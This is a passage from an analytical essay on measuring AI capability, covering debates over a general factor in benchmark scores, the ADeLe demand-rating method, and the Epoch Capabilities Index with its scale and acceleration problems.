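The common factor might also come from obvious differences between models, above all their size. Kearns argues that it largely reflects the number of parameters, based on an analysis of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark whose tasks include spotting sarcasm and naming a shape from drawing code. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that all the factors explained. Size accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

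More than half of the differences therefore had some other source. Kearns also predicted every score from the model's size and kept only the gap between the predicted and actual scores. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. It should have fallen to about zero if size were all that the tasks had in common. Some of the remaining correlation may come from other things that money buys, such as more training data, which parameter count doesn't measure.

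Kearns then built a model in which size affects several capabilities, and those capabilities produce the scores, with some error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the two largest factors now made up 41% and 36%. Kearns takes this to show that the general factor was an illusion. But Kearns had also converted the scores to a scale that stretches differences near the top and bottom. With the conversion alone, and no information about size, the two largest factors made up 41% and 37%, so it was the conversion that had split the dominant factor.

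Kearns also checked how well each approach could predict a task it hadn't used. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18 and predicted the highest scores on the missing one:

| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Kearns's capabilities | 1.16 |
| Principal components | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

Kearns's method did better than principal components, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. The poor result for model size is more informative. Size did worse than both other methods on all 19 tasks, so a model's scores on other tasks provided a good deal of information that its size did not. That is hard to explain if the common factor is only a measure of size.

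Release date is another possible explanation for the common factor. For each of five benchmarks, Krakauer fitted a line to the scores of 19 models by release date, then correlated the models' distances above or below the lines across benchmarks. All ten correlations were still positive, but their average fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu's adjustment for date also shrank the factor without removing it.

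Differences in the amount or quality of training text could explain why some models do better than others across subjects, because a developer that collects more of the web gets more mathematics, law and code at once. Shared training text is a weaker explanation, because if every model had learned from exactly the same text, that text couldn't explain why some did better.

### Whether the factor is weakening

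If the factor reflected one lasting ability, it should stay about as strong from one generation of models to the next. Krakauer argues that it has weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component's share changed as follows:

| Release period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

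The last period includes the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. Krakauer's explanation is that developers had all been training ever larger models on ever more text, and then began to specialize. If so, the earlier uniformity came from their shared method.

The 64% figure is weak evidence. Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models on four benchmarks, which removed any real connection between the benchmarks, and the first component still reached 64% about one time in 20. With only four models, chance would produce such a figure more often. Krakauer accepts that the data can't confirm a second factor in that period.

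The fall from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks, with seven models in each of the two earlier periods, is better evidence but still weak. On the four-benchmark set, the average correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.73, and for any one pair of benchmarks, a drop of that size among so few models could easily be due to chance. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80%. As models approach the maximum score on a test, their scores differ less and chance accounts for more of the remaining differences, which lowers correlations even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as before.

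Krakauer also reports signs of trade-offs between skills. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing the component itself produces negative correlations, because it is much like subtracting each model's own average from its scores. What remains must add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on another. Five equally related tests would give an average of −0.25 even with no trade-off. The pairs that stayed positively related, such as advanced mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59), are more informative, but they come from only 19 models.

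### Developers that improve everything at once

Another possibility is Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where developers work on each skill separately. A company with a large budget can pay for training in mathematics, coding and law, while a poorer one falls behind in all three. Epoch AI points out that benchmark scores would look much the same in a "deep" world, where a single ability underlies them. The difference would matter a great deal for future progress, because in a contingent world developers have to pay for improvements on each benchmark, and broad progress lasts only as long as they can afford it.

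Epoch AI also examined the variation in scores that the first component doesn't explain. A second component gave positive weights to tests of using computers and carrying out office tasks, and negative weights to tests of video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" after a colleague recognized the pattern as "Claude". The five models that scored highest on it all came from Anthropic, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. This suggests that a developer's priorities can shape which tests a model does relatively well on.

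However, it was only borderline significant. The similar models that Epoch AI used to estimate missing scores were probably often from the same developer, so some of the similarity among a developer's models may come from the method. And even if the small component reflects priorities, the large one may not.

### Giving every model the same preparation

If scores depend on what each developer chose to train for, giving all models the same training should change how their scores relate to each other. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a method they call train-before-test, using 61 openly available models and 24 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice tests of language, common sense, science and medicine. They trained a separate copy of every model for each benchmark, 1,464 copies in all, and then tested each copy on the benchmark it was trained for.

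The rankings became much more alike after the extra training. The share of the time that two benchmarks put a typical pair of models in the same order rose from about 76% to about 88%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The first component's share went from 70% to 86% overall, and from 74% to 93% among Alibaba's Qwen models.

These results count against the idea that uneven practice creates the common factor, because the factor became stronger when the models had equal practice. Differences in practice seem to have hidden part of what the models had in common. Epoch AI's second component could reflect one of those differences, since Anthropic's models had probably practiced computer tasks more than most.

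What remained after equal practice was closely related to how much computing power developers had used to train the models. The base models that best predicted recent web text also tended to do best on the benchmarks after the extra training. This may be because more computing power improves a single ability, something like a general grasp of text, that helps with every task, or because it improves many separate skills at once. The largest model had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and none had more than 14 billion, so the factor may be weaker among models of similar size or among today's leading models.

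The results also pose a problem for reading ordinary scores as measures of a general ability, because the rankings agreed this well only after extra training. Zhang and colleagues say that their method compares models' potential, and that ordinary testing is still the way to find out whether a model is ready to use.

The choice of practice material can also affect the score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its score on a mathematics benchmark varied by over 16 percentage points. Their alternative starts with one solved question. The model then practices on the test questions without answers and is rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer. Changing the solved question moved the score by less than a point.

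Wang and Heckel applied this to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and to versions that other researchers had trained further to reason. On the published figures, the reasoning versions led by an average of 27 points. The lead almost vanished after equal preparation, so familiarity with the type of test accounted for much of it. But versions trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, a much stronger model, kept an advantage. Preparation can teach a skill as well as reveal one, so the narrowed gap doesn't prove that the original model could reason just as well all along.

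### What defenders can still claim

A factor can help predict performance even if it is not a single mechanism. In the five-skill example, a model's total on four of the tests accounts for 69% of the differences between models on the fifth. If an ability is any lasting property that would explain or predict success on many tasks, then having high levels of most of those skills is an ability. People use "physically fit" in much the same way, to describe the combined condition of the heart, lungs and muscles.

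This is a sound defense of claim 4 as a prediction, but the prediction would fail for a task that depended on a sixth skill, and nobody can tell from the factor alone which new tasks would. Claim 4 also explains little. A model in the example answers medical questions well because it has skills B, C, D and E, and calling it generally capable adds nothing to that explanation.

Defenders can also point out that size may be a cause of ability, in which case the two aren't competing explanations of the scores. Years of schooling make people better at algebra, but skill at algebra is still distinct from schooling. In Kearns's own model, size affects scores through capabilities, though Kearns stresses that the analysis can't establish causes.

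This reply defends the idea that models have abilities, but not that they have a single general one. Size could improve a model's memory for facts and its arithmetic through unrelated mechanisms. Scores in the two would then correlate across models of different sizes, but not among models of the same size. In the studies by Kearns and Krakauer, a substantial correlation remained after they adjusted for size or date, so something else also connects the tasks. It could be one ability, shared skills, skills that improve one another, or developers that are better at everything they attempt. The evidence supports using the factor to predict scores on familiar kinds of test, but it doesn't favor a single ability over the other three explanations.

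### Results that would favor one explanation

The explanations make different predictions about experiments that researchers could run:

| Explanation | Extra mathematics training for one of two identical models | An unfamiliar test for models of similar size and age |
|---|---|---|
| One underlying ability | Scores rise in unrelated subjects too | Models with high general scores do best |
| Overlapping skills | Scores rise on tests that use the same skills | They do best if the test needs skills they have |
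| Skills that help one another | Scores rise in connected subjects, perhaps only after further training | They do best if their skills help with the new task |
| Size or age affecting each skill separately | Only mathematics improves | They have no clear advantage |
| Developers improving everything | Only mathematics improves | They have no clear advantage |

In the training experiment, finding no improvement elsewhere would be strong evidence against a single ability only if the training had clearly improved mathematical performance in general, not just on one type of problem.

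In the deep world, Epoch AI's proposed unfamiliar test should correlate with general scores at roughly 0.68, like existing benchmarks from different categories. Testing about 15 models would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that strong. The pattern puzzles' weak correlation with standard benchmarks may not be evidence for the contingent world, because a model that reasons well could have failed the puzzles if it couldn't process the images accurately.

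Researchers would also need to choose the test before seeing any results. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract attention when top models do badly on them, so a search through well-known benchmarks would turn up too many that seem to count against a general ability. Using models with published training data would also help, because researchers could then check that the task was unfamiliar.

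## Ability scales built from what tasks demand

A factor analysis can only find abilities in which the tested models differ. If every model in a study can add two-digit numbers, or if none can, addition explains none of the differences between them, so no factor for it will appear. The ADeLe Team, who are building an alternative, conclude that factors describe a generation of models and will change when new models arrive. Item response theory has a similar weakness. It estimates the models' abilities and the items' difficulty from the same table of right and wrong answers, and according to *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), its estimates for an item depend partly on how able the models in the table are.

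The criticism is sound, but the ADeLe Team take it too far when they think it inconsistent to say that models have only one to three abilities and also that their skills are uneven. Both claims can be true, because a factor that accounts for 70% of the variation leaves 30% for the strengths and weaknesses of particular models.

Their own defense of ability-level readings starts with the items:

1. A rater can judge how much of an ability, such as logical reasoning, an item demands without seeing any model's answer.
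2. A model succeeds less often as that demand rises.
3. The level at which it starts to fail shows how much of the ability it has, whatever other models can do.
4. These levels help to predict its success on items it hasn't tried.
5. So a model's results, sorted by demand, can measure its abilities.

### From ratings to a profile

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, introduced a method of this kind called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". *Nature* published a later version in 2026. The method has five steps:

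1. **Choose the scales.** Eleven of the 18 scales are for general abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds. Five are for knowledge of different fields. The other two are for how unusual an item is and how long it takes. A separate number records how hard the answer is to guess.
2. **Write a rubric for each scale.** It describes levels 0 to 5+ and gives three examples of each. For knowledge of natural sciences, levels 1 to 5 correspond to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. As a rule of thumb, each level should be one that about a tenth as many people can manage as the level below.
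3. **Rate the items.** GPT-4o, a language model, read each item alongside each rubric and chose a level. It rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which took about 290,000 ratings.
4. **Draw a curve for each scale.** The researchers group the items by level and calculate how often the model succeeds at each. They leave out any item that makes a higher demand on some other scale, since that demand might explain a failure. Then they fit a falling S-shaped curve.
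5. **Read off the ability.** This is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. The 18 levels together are the model's ability profile.

Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, got 62% of the natural-science knowledge items right, and its ability came out at 4.3. If testers added hundreds of copies of the level 5 items, its score would fall below 40%, but the curve and the ability of 4.3 would stay the same.

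### One item and two models

One item in the collection is a medical calculation about a 58-year-old man. Suppose that two imaginary models have an ability of 5 on every scale, except that model B has only 3 in knowledge of applied sciences, which includes medicine. Zhou and colleagues suggest a simple formula for turning the gap between ability and demand into a chance of success:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − demand))

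For five of the 18 scales, this gives:

| Scale | Item's demand | Model A's chance | Model B's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of applied sciences | 5 | 50% | 12% |
| Knowledge of natural sciences | 4 | 73% | 73% |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 88% | 88% |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 95% | 95% |
| Understanding other minds | 0 | 99% | 99% |

The next step is to combine the 18 chances with a 19th, the chance of guessing the answer. Of the simple rules that Zhou and colleagues tried, the best at telling successes from failures was

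prediction = [(*c*₁^0.25 + *c*₂^0.25 + … + *c*₁₉^0.25) / 19]⁴

where each *c* is one of the chances. If guessing is hopeless, the prediction is 73% for A and 69% for B. The rule puts the models in the right order but barely separates them, because the 17 demands on which they are equal swamp the one that B can't meet. Taking the lowest chance instead gives 50% for A and 12% for B. That is more believable, since an ability of 5 is supposed to mean solving half of the items whose highest demand is 5.

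*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) takes this second approach, in which the weakest required ability limits success. For example, a person with excellent spatial reasoning still can't drive without having learned the movements. The paper combines demand ratings with measurement layouts, a method that John Burden and colleagues described in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023). A layout is a network that connects an item's demands and a system's abilities and biases to the system's success on that item. Software works backward from the system's successes and failures to the abilities that probably produced them. As *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains, researchers supply the demands in a layout, whereas with item response theory they have to infer how hard each item is. According to Zhou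 and colleagues, the drawback is that experts have had to design the layouts and rate the items themselves.

### Predicting success on new items

For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a program on each model's past successes and failures, so it could learn which demands mattered. They did this for 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek.

The table shows how often the program gives a higher chance of success to an item that a model gets right than to one it gets wrong, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the stronger ones. Guessing would score 0.50. "New" tasks and benchmarks were left out of the program's training.

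| What the program knows about each item | New items, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Six of the ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Only length, unusualness and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Full text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Average of numerical codes for its words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

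On familiar tasks, predictions based on the ratings were no better than those of a language model reading the text. The ratings did better on new tasks, and their advantage was larger on new benchmarks, where the claim that abilities carry over matters most. On those benchmarks, the predicted chances of success were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the language model.

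The third row shows that length, unusualness and guessability predict a good deal of the models' success, even though they aren't abilities. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that benchmark items are often harder or easier for reasons unrelated to what the benchmarks are supposed to measure. However, the program did almost as well without those three ratings (0.83, 0.80 and 0.73), so the ability and knowledge scales don't depend on them.

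High ratings on several scales could just mean that an item is hard. To show that separate abilities improve the predictions, the researchers would need to compare their ratings with a single rating of overall difficulty. The 2025 preprint doesn't include that comparison.

### Checking what a benchmark measures

The ratings can also show whether a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure, even before any model takes it. A good test of logical reasoning has items that demand different levels of logical reasoning and not much else. Zhou and colleagues found that questions from a civil service exam, which are supposed to test logical reasoning, also demand a lot of several other abilities. Some benchmarks of reasoning about time have too narrow a range of demands to show where a model starts to fail.

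In 2026 the ADeLe Team published validity percentages for 14 benchmarks. SciBench, a test of scientific problem-solving, scored highest, at 40%. Nine benchmarks scored 0%, including questions from the SAT and the LSAT, an American law school admission test. The percentage appears to be the number of scales that a benchmark is claimed to measure and does measure, divided by the number that it is claimed to measure, does measure, or both. For SciBench, that is two out of five.

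This standard is harsh, because a score of 0% doesn't mean that LSAT questions require no logic. If nearly all of them require about the same amount, they can't locate a model's limit, but they can show whether it can handle that amount. Researchers could also fill the gaps by combining items from several benchmarks to cover every level.

### Whether a language model can rate demands

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 items per scale, with three raters per item, and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and 0.7 is the usual threshold for good agreement.

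That agreement is weaker than it sounds, because on a six-level scale, two raters who were always exactly one level apart would still score about 0.83. Agreement was only 0.75 for knowledge of applied sciences, which determines the predictions in the medical example. If the true demand there were 4 instead of 5, the weakest-ability rule would give A a 73% chance instead of 50%, and B 27% instead of 12%. Random errors like this partly cancel out over thousands of items, so they distort a prediction about one item more than a model's profile.

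The predictions are better evidence for the ratings, since careless ratings could not have predicted success on new benchmarks so well. It would still help to have people who didn't write the rubrics apply them.

### Human difficulty and machine difficulty

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, checked the levels against people's results on five sets of test questions, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS. Each step up a scale was meant to make success 10 times rarer. They estimated that a step makes it about 32 times rarer for the time an item takes, 17 times for attention and 5 times for knowledge, but hardly changes it for comprehension or spatial reasoning. For understanding other minds, higher levels seemed slightly easier, though there were few hard items.

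An ability of 4 in attention is therefore not equivalent to an ability of 4 in comprehension. Someone can still compare two models on the same scale, but a model's profile doesn't show that it is better at one ability than at another.

Even these corrections are uncertain. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so Romero and colleagues had language models estimate everyone's success from the results of particular groups. To test this, they had the models estimate a full sample's results from those of one group within it. This worked well on a set of reasoning puzzles. On TIMSS, the estimates correlated only about 0.5 to 0.7 with the real results, while the group's unadjusted results correlated about 0.83.

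A deeper problem is that the rubrics describe what is hard for people. Replacing Beth with Ngozi in a word problem changes none of its demands, so the ratings imply the same chance of success. A model that handles unfamiliar names poorly would do worse, and its profile wouldn't show why. Still, the 15 models tested tended to succeed less often as most of the demands rose, so the ratings do track difficulty for machines on average. The fitted curves are not independent evidence of this, because Zhou and colleagues assumed that success drops to zero by level 20, which forces every curve downward.

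That assumption matters more as models improve. OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15, still solved many level 5 items on some scales. In such cases, a model's estimated ability lies above 5, where there are no items, and depends heavily on the assumed drop. Success was also harder to predict for models like o1 that reason at length. For o1, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard items and propose a second rubric for levels 5 to 10, which would be needed to measure models as strong as GPT-6 Astra.

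### Several abilities or one

Researchers choose the scales partly by judgment. Zhou and colleagues adapted theirs from research on people, animals and AI, and other groups have drawn up different lists. The ADeLe Team say the initial list matters little as long as researchers check which scales predict success. But six ratings predicted almost as well as 19, so good predictions don't show that there are exactly 18 abilities. The scales also overlap. An item that demands level 4 in both logical reasoning and critical thinking counts toward both curves, and failing it lowers both ability scores.

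The evidence for more than one ability is stronger. Among the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on size. Training models to reason step by step clearly improved their logical and quantitative reasoning, even in fairly small models, which still lagged in knowledge. If one ability governed everything, greater size and reasoning training should each have raised scores on all the abilities. These results support specific versions of claim 3, such as that a model reasons well about quantities but knows little medicine.

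This doesn't rule out a general ability alongside the specific ones, because a method that looks at each model separately can't show whether models that are strong on one scale tend to be strong on the rest. But it does show that claim 4 leaves out how differently two models with similar averages can perform on a particular task. Averaged over the 18 scales, model A has an ability of 5.0 and model B 4.9, yet by the weakest-ability rule A is four times as likely to get the medical calculation right.

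## How many benchmarks become one capability index

Averaging scores gives a fair comparison only if every model has been tested on the same benchmarks, which is rare. Testers tend to stop running a benchmark once leading models score close to 100%, and most older models would score close to zero on its replacements. A capability index avoids this problem by estimating one number per model from whichever benchmarks it has been tested on. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which put GPT-6 Astra slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025).

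### The formula

Ho and colleagues assume that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model has the same capability on every benchmark. A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and its slope is how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs only about 13.

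This is a version of item response theory, which educational testers use to compare pupils who sat different exams. Ho and colleagues apply it to each benchmark's overall score instead of to individual answers, because question-level results often aren't available. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark in two would double its influence on the index.

### Comparing models that took different tests

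Suppose an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 0.1, and two models get these scores:

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 12% |
| Model B | 99.3% | 73% |

Turning the formula around gives the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty:

*C* − *D* = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

Model A is 20 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 20 below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 40 points harder. Model B is 10 points above the new benchmark's difficulty, which puts it 30 points above A. A third model that scored 27% on the old benchmark and never took the new one would be 10 points below the old benchmark's difficulty and 60 points below B. That comparison would hold even if B had never taken the old benchmark, because A took both.

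The old benchmark is saturated for B, so B's score on it is a poor guide to B's capability. If B had scored two percentage points lower on the old benchmark, the formula would put B 36 points above that benchmark's difficulty instead of 50. The same drop on the new benchmark would lower B's estimated capability by only one point.

Nobody knows the slopes in advance, so software looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues estimated 253 quantities from 1,324 scores, or about five scores per quantity. The scores came from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and covered only about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their method fits only the scores that exist, whereas Epoch AI's analysis of "Claudiness" filled the gaps with estimates.

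Missing scores can still bias the index if developers publish only flattering ones. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running some benchmarks itself and by using independent leaderboards, which report results good or bad.

### Where 130 and 150 come from

On Ho and colleagues' original scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Neither scale is more accurate, because the benchmark scores don't determine the zero point or the size of a unit. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, because the gaps between them stay the same. Multiplying them all by 24 widens the gaps, but dividing every slope by 24 cancels the effect, so the predicted scores are again unchanged.

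Calling one model a certain percentage more capable than another therefore makes no sense. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the new scale and 46% higher on the old one. But a gap that is twice as large as another on one scale is also twice as large on the other, as with temperature differences in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

### How well the index predicts scores

To test the formula, Ho and colleagues repeatedly hid a tenth of the scores and predicted them from the rest. The predictions accounted for 86% of the variation, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. The 86% overstates how well the method works, because much of the variation comes from some benchmarks being far easier than others. Within single benchmarks, where those differences don't matter, the fitted curves accounted for an average of 71% of the variation if there were more than 25 scores and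 81% if there were more than 40. But this test was easier in another way, because the curves had already been fitted to the same scores. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, which fits with Epoch AI's second component.

Ho and colleagues also checked whether the trend depended on a few benchmarks. With all of them included, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on the original scale, or about 13 points on the current one. When they dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the median rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. So no small group of benchmarks was responsible for the trend. But random dropping can't correct a bias in the whole collection, which Ho and colleagues think probably leans toward subjects such as mathematics and reasoning.

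Ho and colleagues also checked whether developers train their models to do well on particular tests. They estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading developers had reported and from benchmarks that they hadn't. The estimates from the first group were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to two or three months of progress. The difference wasn't statistically significant, though with nine benchmarks in one group and ten in the other, a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

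They also compared the index with time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Index scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. This was useful outside support in 2025, but Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists METR's time horizons among the index's own benchmarks, so agreement between the two is no longer independent evidence.

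### The 2026 revision and current values

By September 2026 the index covered 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Before fitting, Epoch AI adjusts scores for guessing, so 40% on a test with four options per question becomes 20%. It also corrects for known errors in answer keys. If testers have run a model in several settings, it takes the best score on each benchmark, which slightly favors models that had more attempts.

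In November, Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. The old method found one best set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. The new method is Bayesian and draws thousands of plausible sets, favoring those that fit the scores well. A model's published number is its average capability across these sets, with an interval that contains the middle 90% of those values. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026), Álvarez and Barry say the change gives better-justified uncertainty and allows models to be compared directly. For example, if model A is ahead of model B in 70% of the sets, A has a 70% chance of being more capable, assuming the formula is right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because Epoch AI fixes them at 130 and 150 in every set. Every other model's interval shows how uncertain its position is relative to those two.

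The new method cannot use scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that this choice affects the results. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, for example, the formula puts a model 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty if it scores 99.9%, but 92 points above if it scores 99.99%. Epoch AI's rule that a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% should limit the effect, because those scores also help determine the model's position.

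These are some of the values that Epoch AI gave in early September, before the change of method:

| Model | Developer | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |
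| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 154.6 | 152.5 to 157.1 |

The order of the first four is very uncertain because their intervals overlap almost completely. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now lead the index.

### Four numbers instead of one

A single number works badly for placing people and models on the same scale. Most people do almost perfectly on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and little better than chance on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. If one capability determined every score, the benchmark that is harder for people would also be harder for models.

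An August 2026 extension of the index therefore scores each model and each group of people on four abilities: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (working through long tasks), and an ability based mostly on older question-answering tests. It weights the four abilities differently for each benchmark, and it predicts left-out scores much better than a single number does. It puts the leading models above every human group, including committees of experts, in scientific knowledge and reasoning, but below human experts in fluid intelligence.

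With the extra detail, the scores alone no longer determine the result. They fill only 6% of the table, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the software produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed on the abilities under two added assumptions, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. The second assumption is reasonable, but it produces some of the progress in the results. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently on agentic capabilities.

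### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

The index's zero and unit are arbitrary, but a deeper problem is that its points may not all represent the same amount of capability. Epoch AI says that a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no current measure, including the index, can support this claim. A rise from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 70 to 80, but the essay argues that nothing comparable makes two 10-point rises equal gains in capability.

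The objection starts from the S-shaped curve, which determines how large each gain in capability is. Suppose four successive models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on one benchmark. On the curve, capability rises by the same amount each time. If capability rose in a straight line with the score, the gains would be 23, 15 and 7 points, so progress would be slowing. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted hidden scores as well as the S-curve did (the line explained 87% of the variation and the S-curve 86%).

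Combining many benchmarks narrows the possibilities, but only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and steepness. If the shapes can vary, the data determine little more than the order of the models. The essay accepts that a different curve would probably not change the broad picture, and treats the choice of benchmarks as the bigger concern. Designers make new tests to distinguish between the latest models, so a change in the tests can be mistaken for a change in the models.

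Even a perfect scale of success on benchmark questions might not be a scale of capability. METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's index differ on how much Claude Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5. The time horizon rises from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, an increase larger than all the progress that led to Opus 4.5. On Epoch AI's index, the same step is 5 points, while the step from the original GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 is 24. Both measures put the three models in the same order, but neither can show how large the gaps between models really are.

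Defenders can answer that a point on the index does have a definite meaning. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a gain of 10 points always multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, wherever the model starts. This is a good reason to use the scale for predicting scores, provided that the curves fit. It doesn't show that the gains are equally valuable or equally hard to achieve. Defenders can also point out that many uses of the index need no such assumption:

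| Question | What the index has to get right |
|---|---|
| Which of two models is more capable overall? | Their order |
| How many months is one developer behind another? | The order of models, plus their release dates |
| What will a model score on a benchmark in the index? | The model's position on that benchmark's curve |
| Has progress sped up? | The relative size of steps |
| When will a straight-line trend reach a given level? | The relative size of steps |
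| Is one model twice as capable as another? | The size of steps and a true zero, which the index lacks |

Some trends, such as the lag between developers, can be measured from ranks alone. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 and ranks between GPT-5.3 Codex, which held the record in February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which took it in March. Moonshot was therefore four or five months behind the leading developer. Stretching or squeezing any part of the scale would not change that figure.

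### The speed-up of 2024

Claims about acceleration are much less secure. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress at the frontier rose 1.95-fold around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Epoch AI's later figures are 6 points a year for the best models that don't reason at length and 14 for those that do. But stretching the part of the scale below the April 2024 frontier to twice its length would remove the acceleration without changing any model's rank. Ho and colleagues' method for detecting accelerations also reported one 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

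The essay suggests that new benchmarks may have caused some of the apparent speed-up. Reasoning models came out at about the same time as many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and these tests suited the models. Benchmarks from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, so they separate similar models more sharply. The essay calls this evidence far from conclusive.

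A benchmark that covers a wide range of capability would be the best check, because the same test would measure models from before and after the change. WeirdML comes close because its slope is shallow, and it showed no acceleration. Time horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks did show acceleration, but the essay argues that both also combine easier tests with steeper, harder ones. The index is therefore strong evidence that models kept improving, but much weaker evidence that they began to improve twice as fast.

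The same problem affects newer indexes, such as METR's MCI and Anthropic's AECI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the MCI's modelling method in an appendix. METR estimated that progress on the AECI had accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026), and warned that the cause was uncertain. That figure also depends on the scale, since it assumes that a point gained in 2026 represents as much progress as a point gained earlier.

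## The argument that science and forecasting need ability terms

Forecasters keep using capability indexes despite the doubts about their scale, partly because they have few alternatives. Their case for ability terms goes roughly like this:

1. Benchmarks saturate within a few years.
2. Many forecasts are about models and tasks that don't exist yet.
3. To get from old scores to new tasks, a forecaster needs a quantity that outlasts any one test.
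4. A lasting property that predicts a model's success on many tasks is an ability.
5. So these forecasters rely on ability terms, whether or not they say so.

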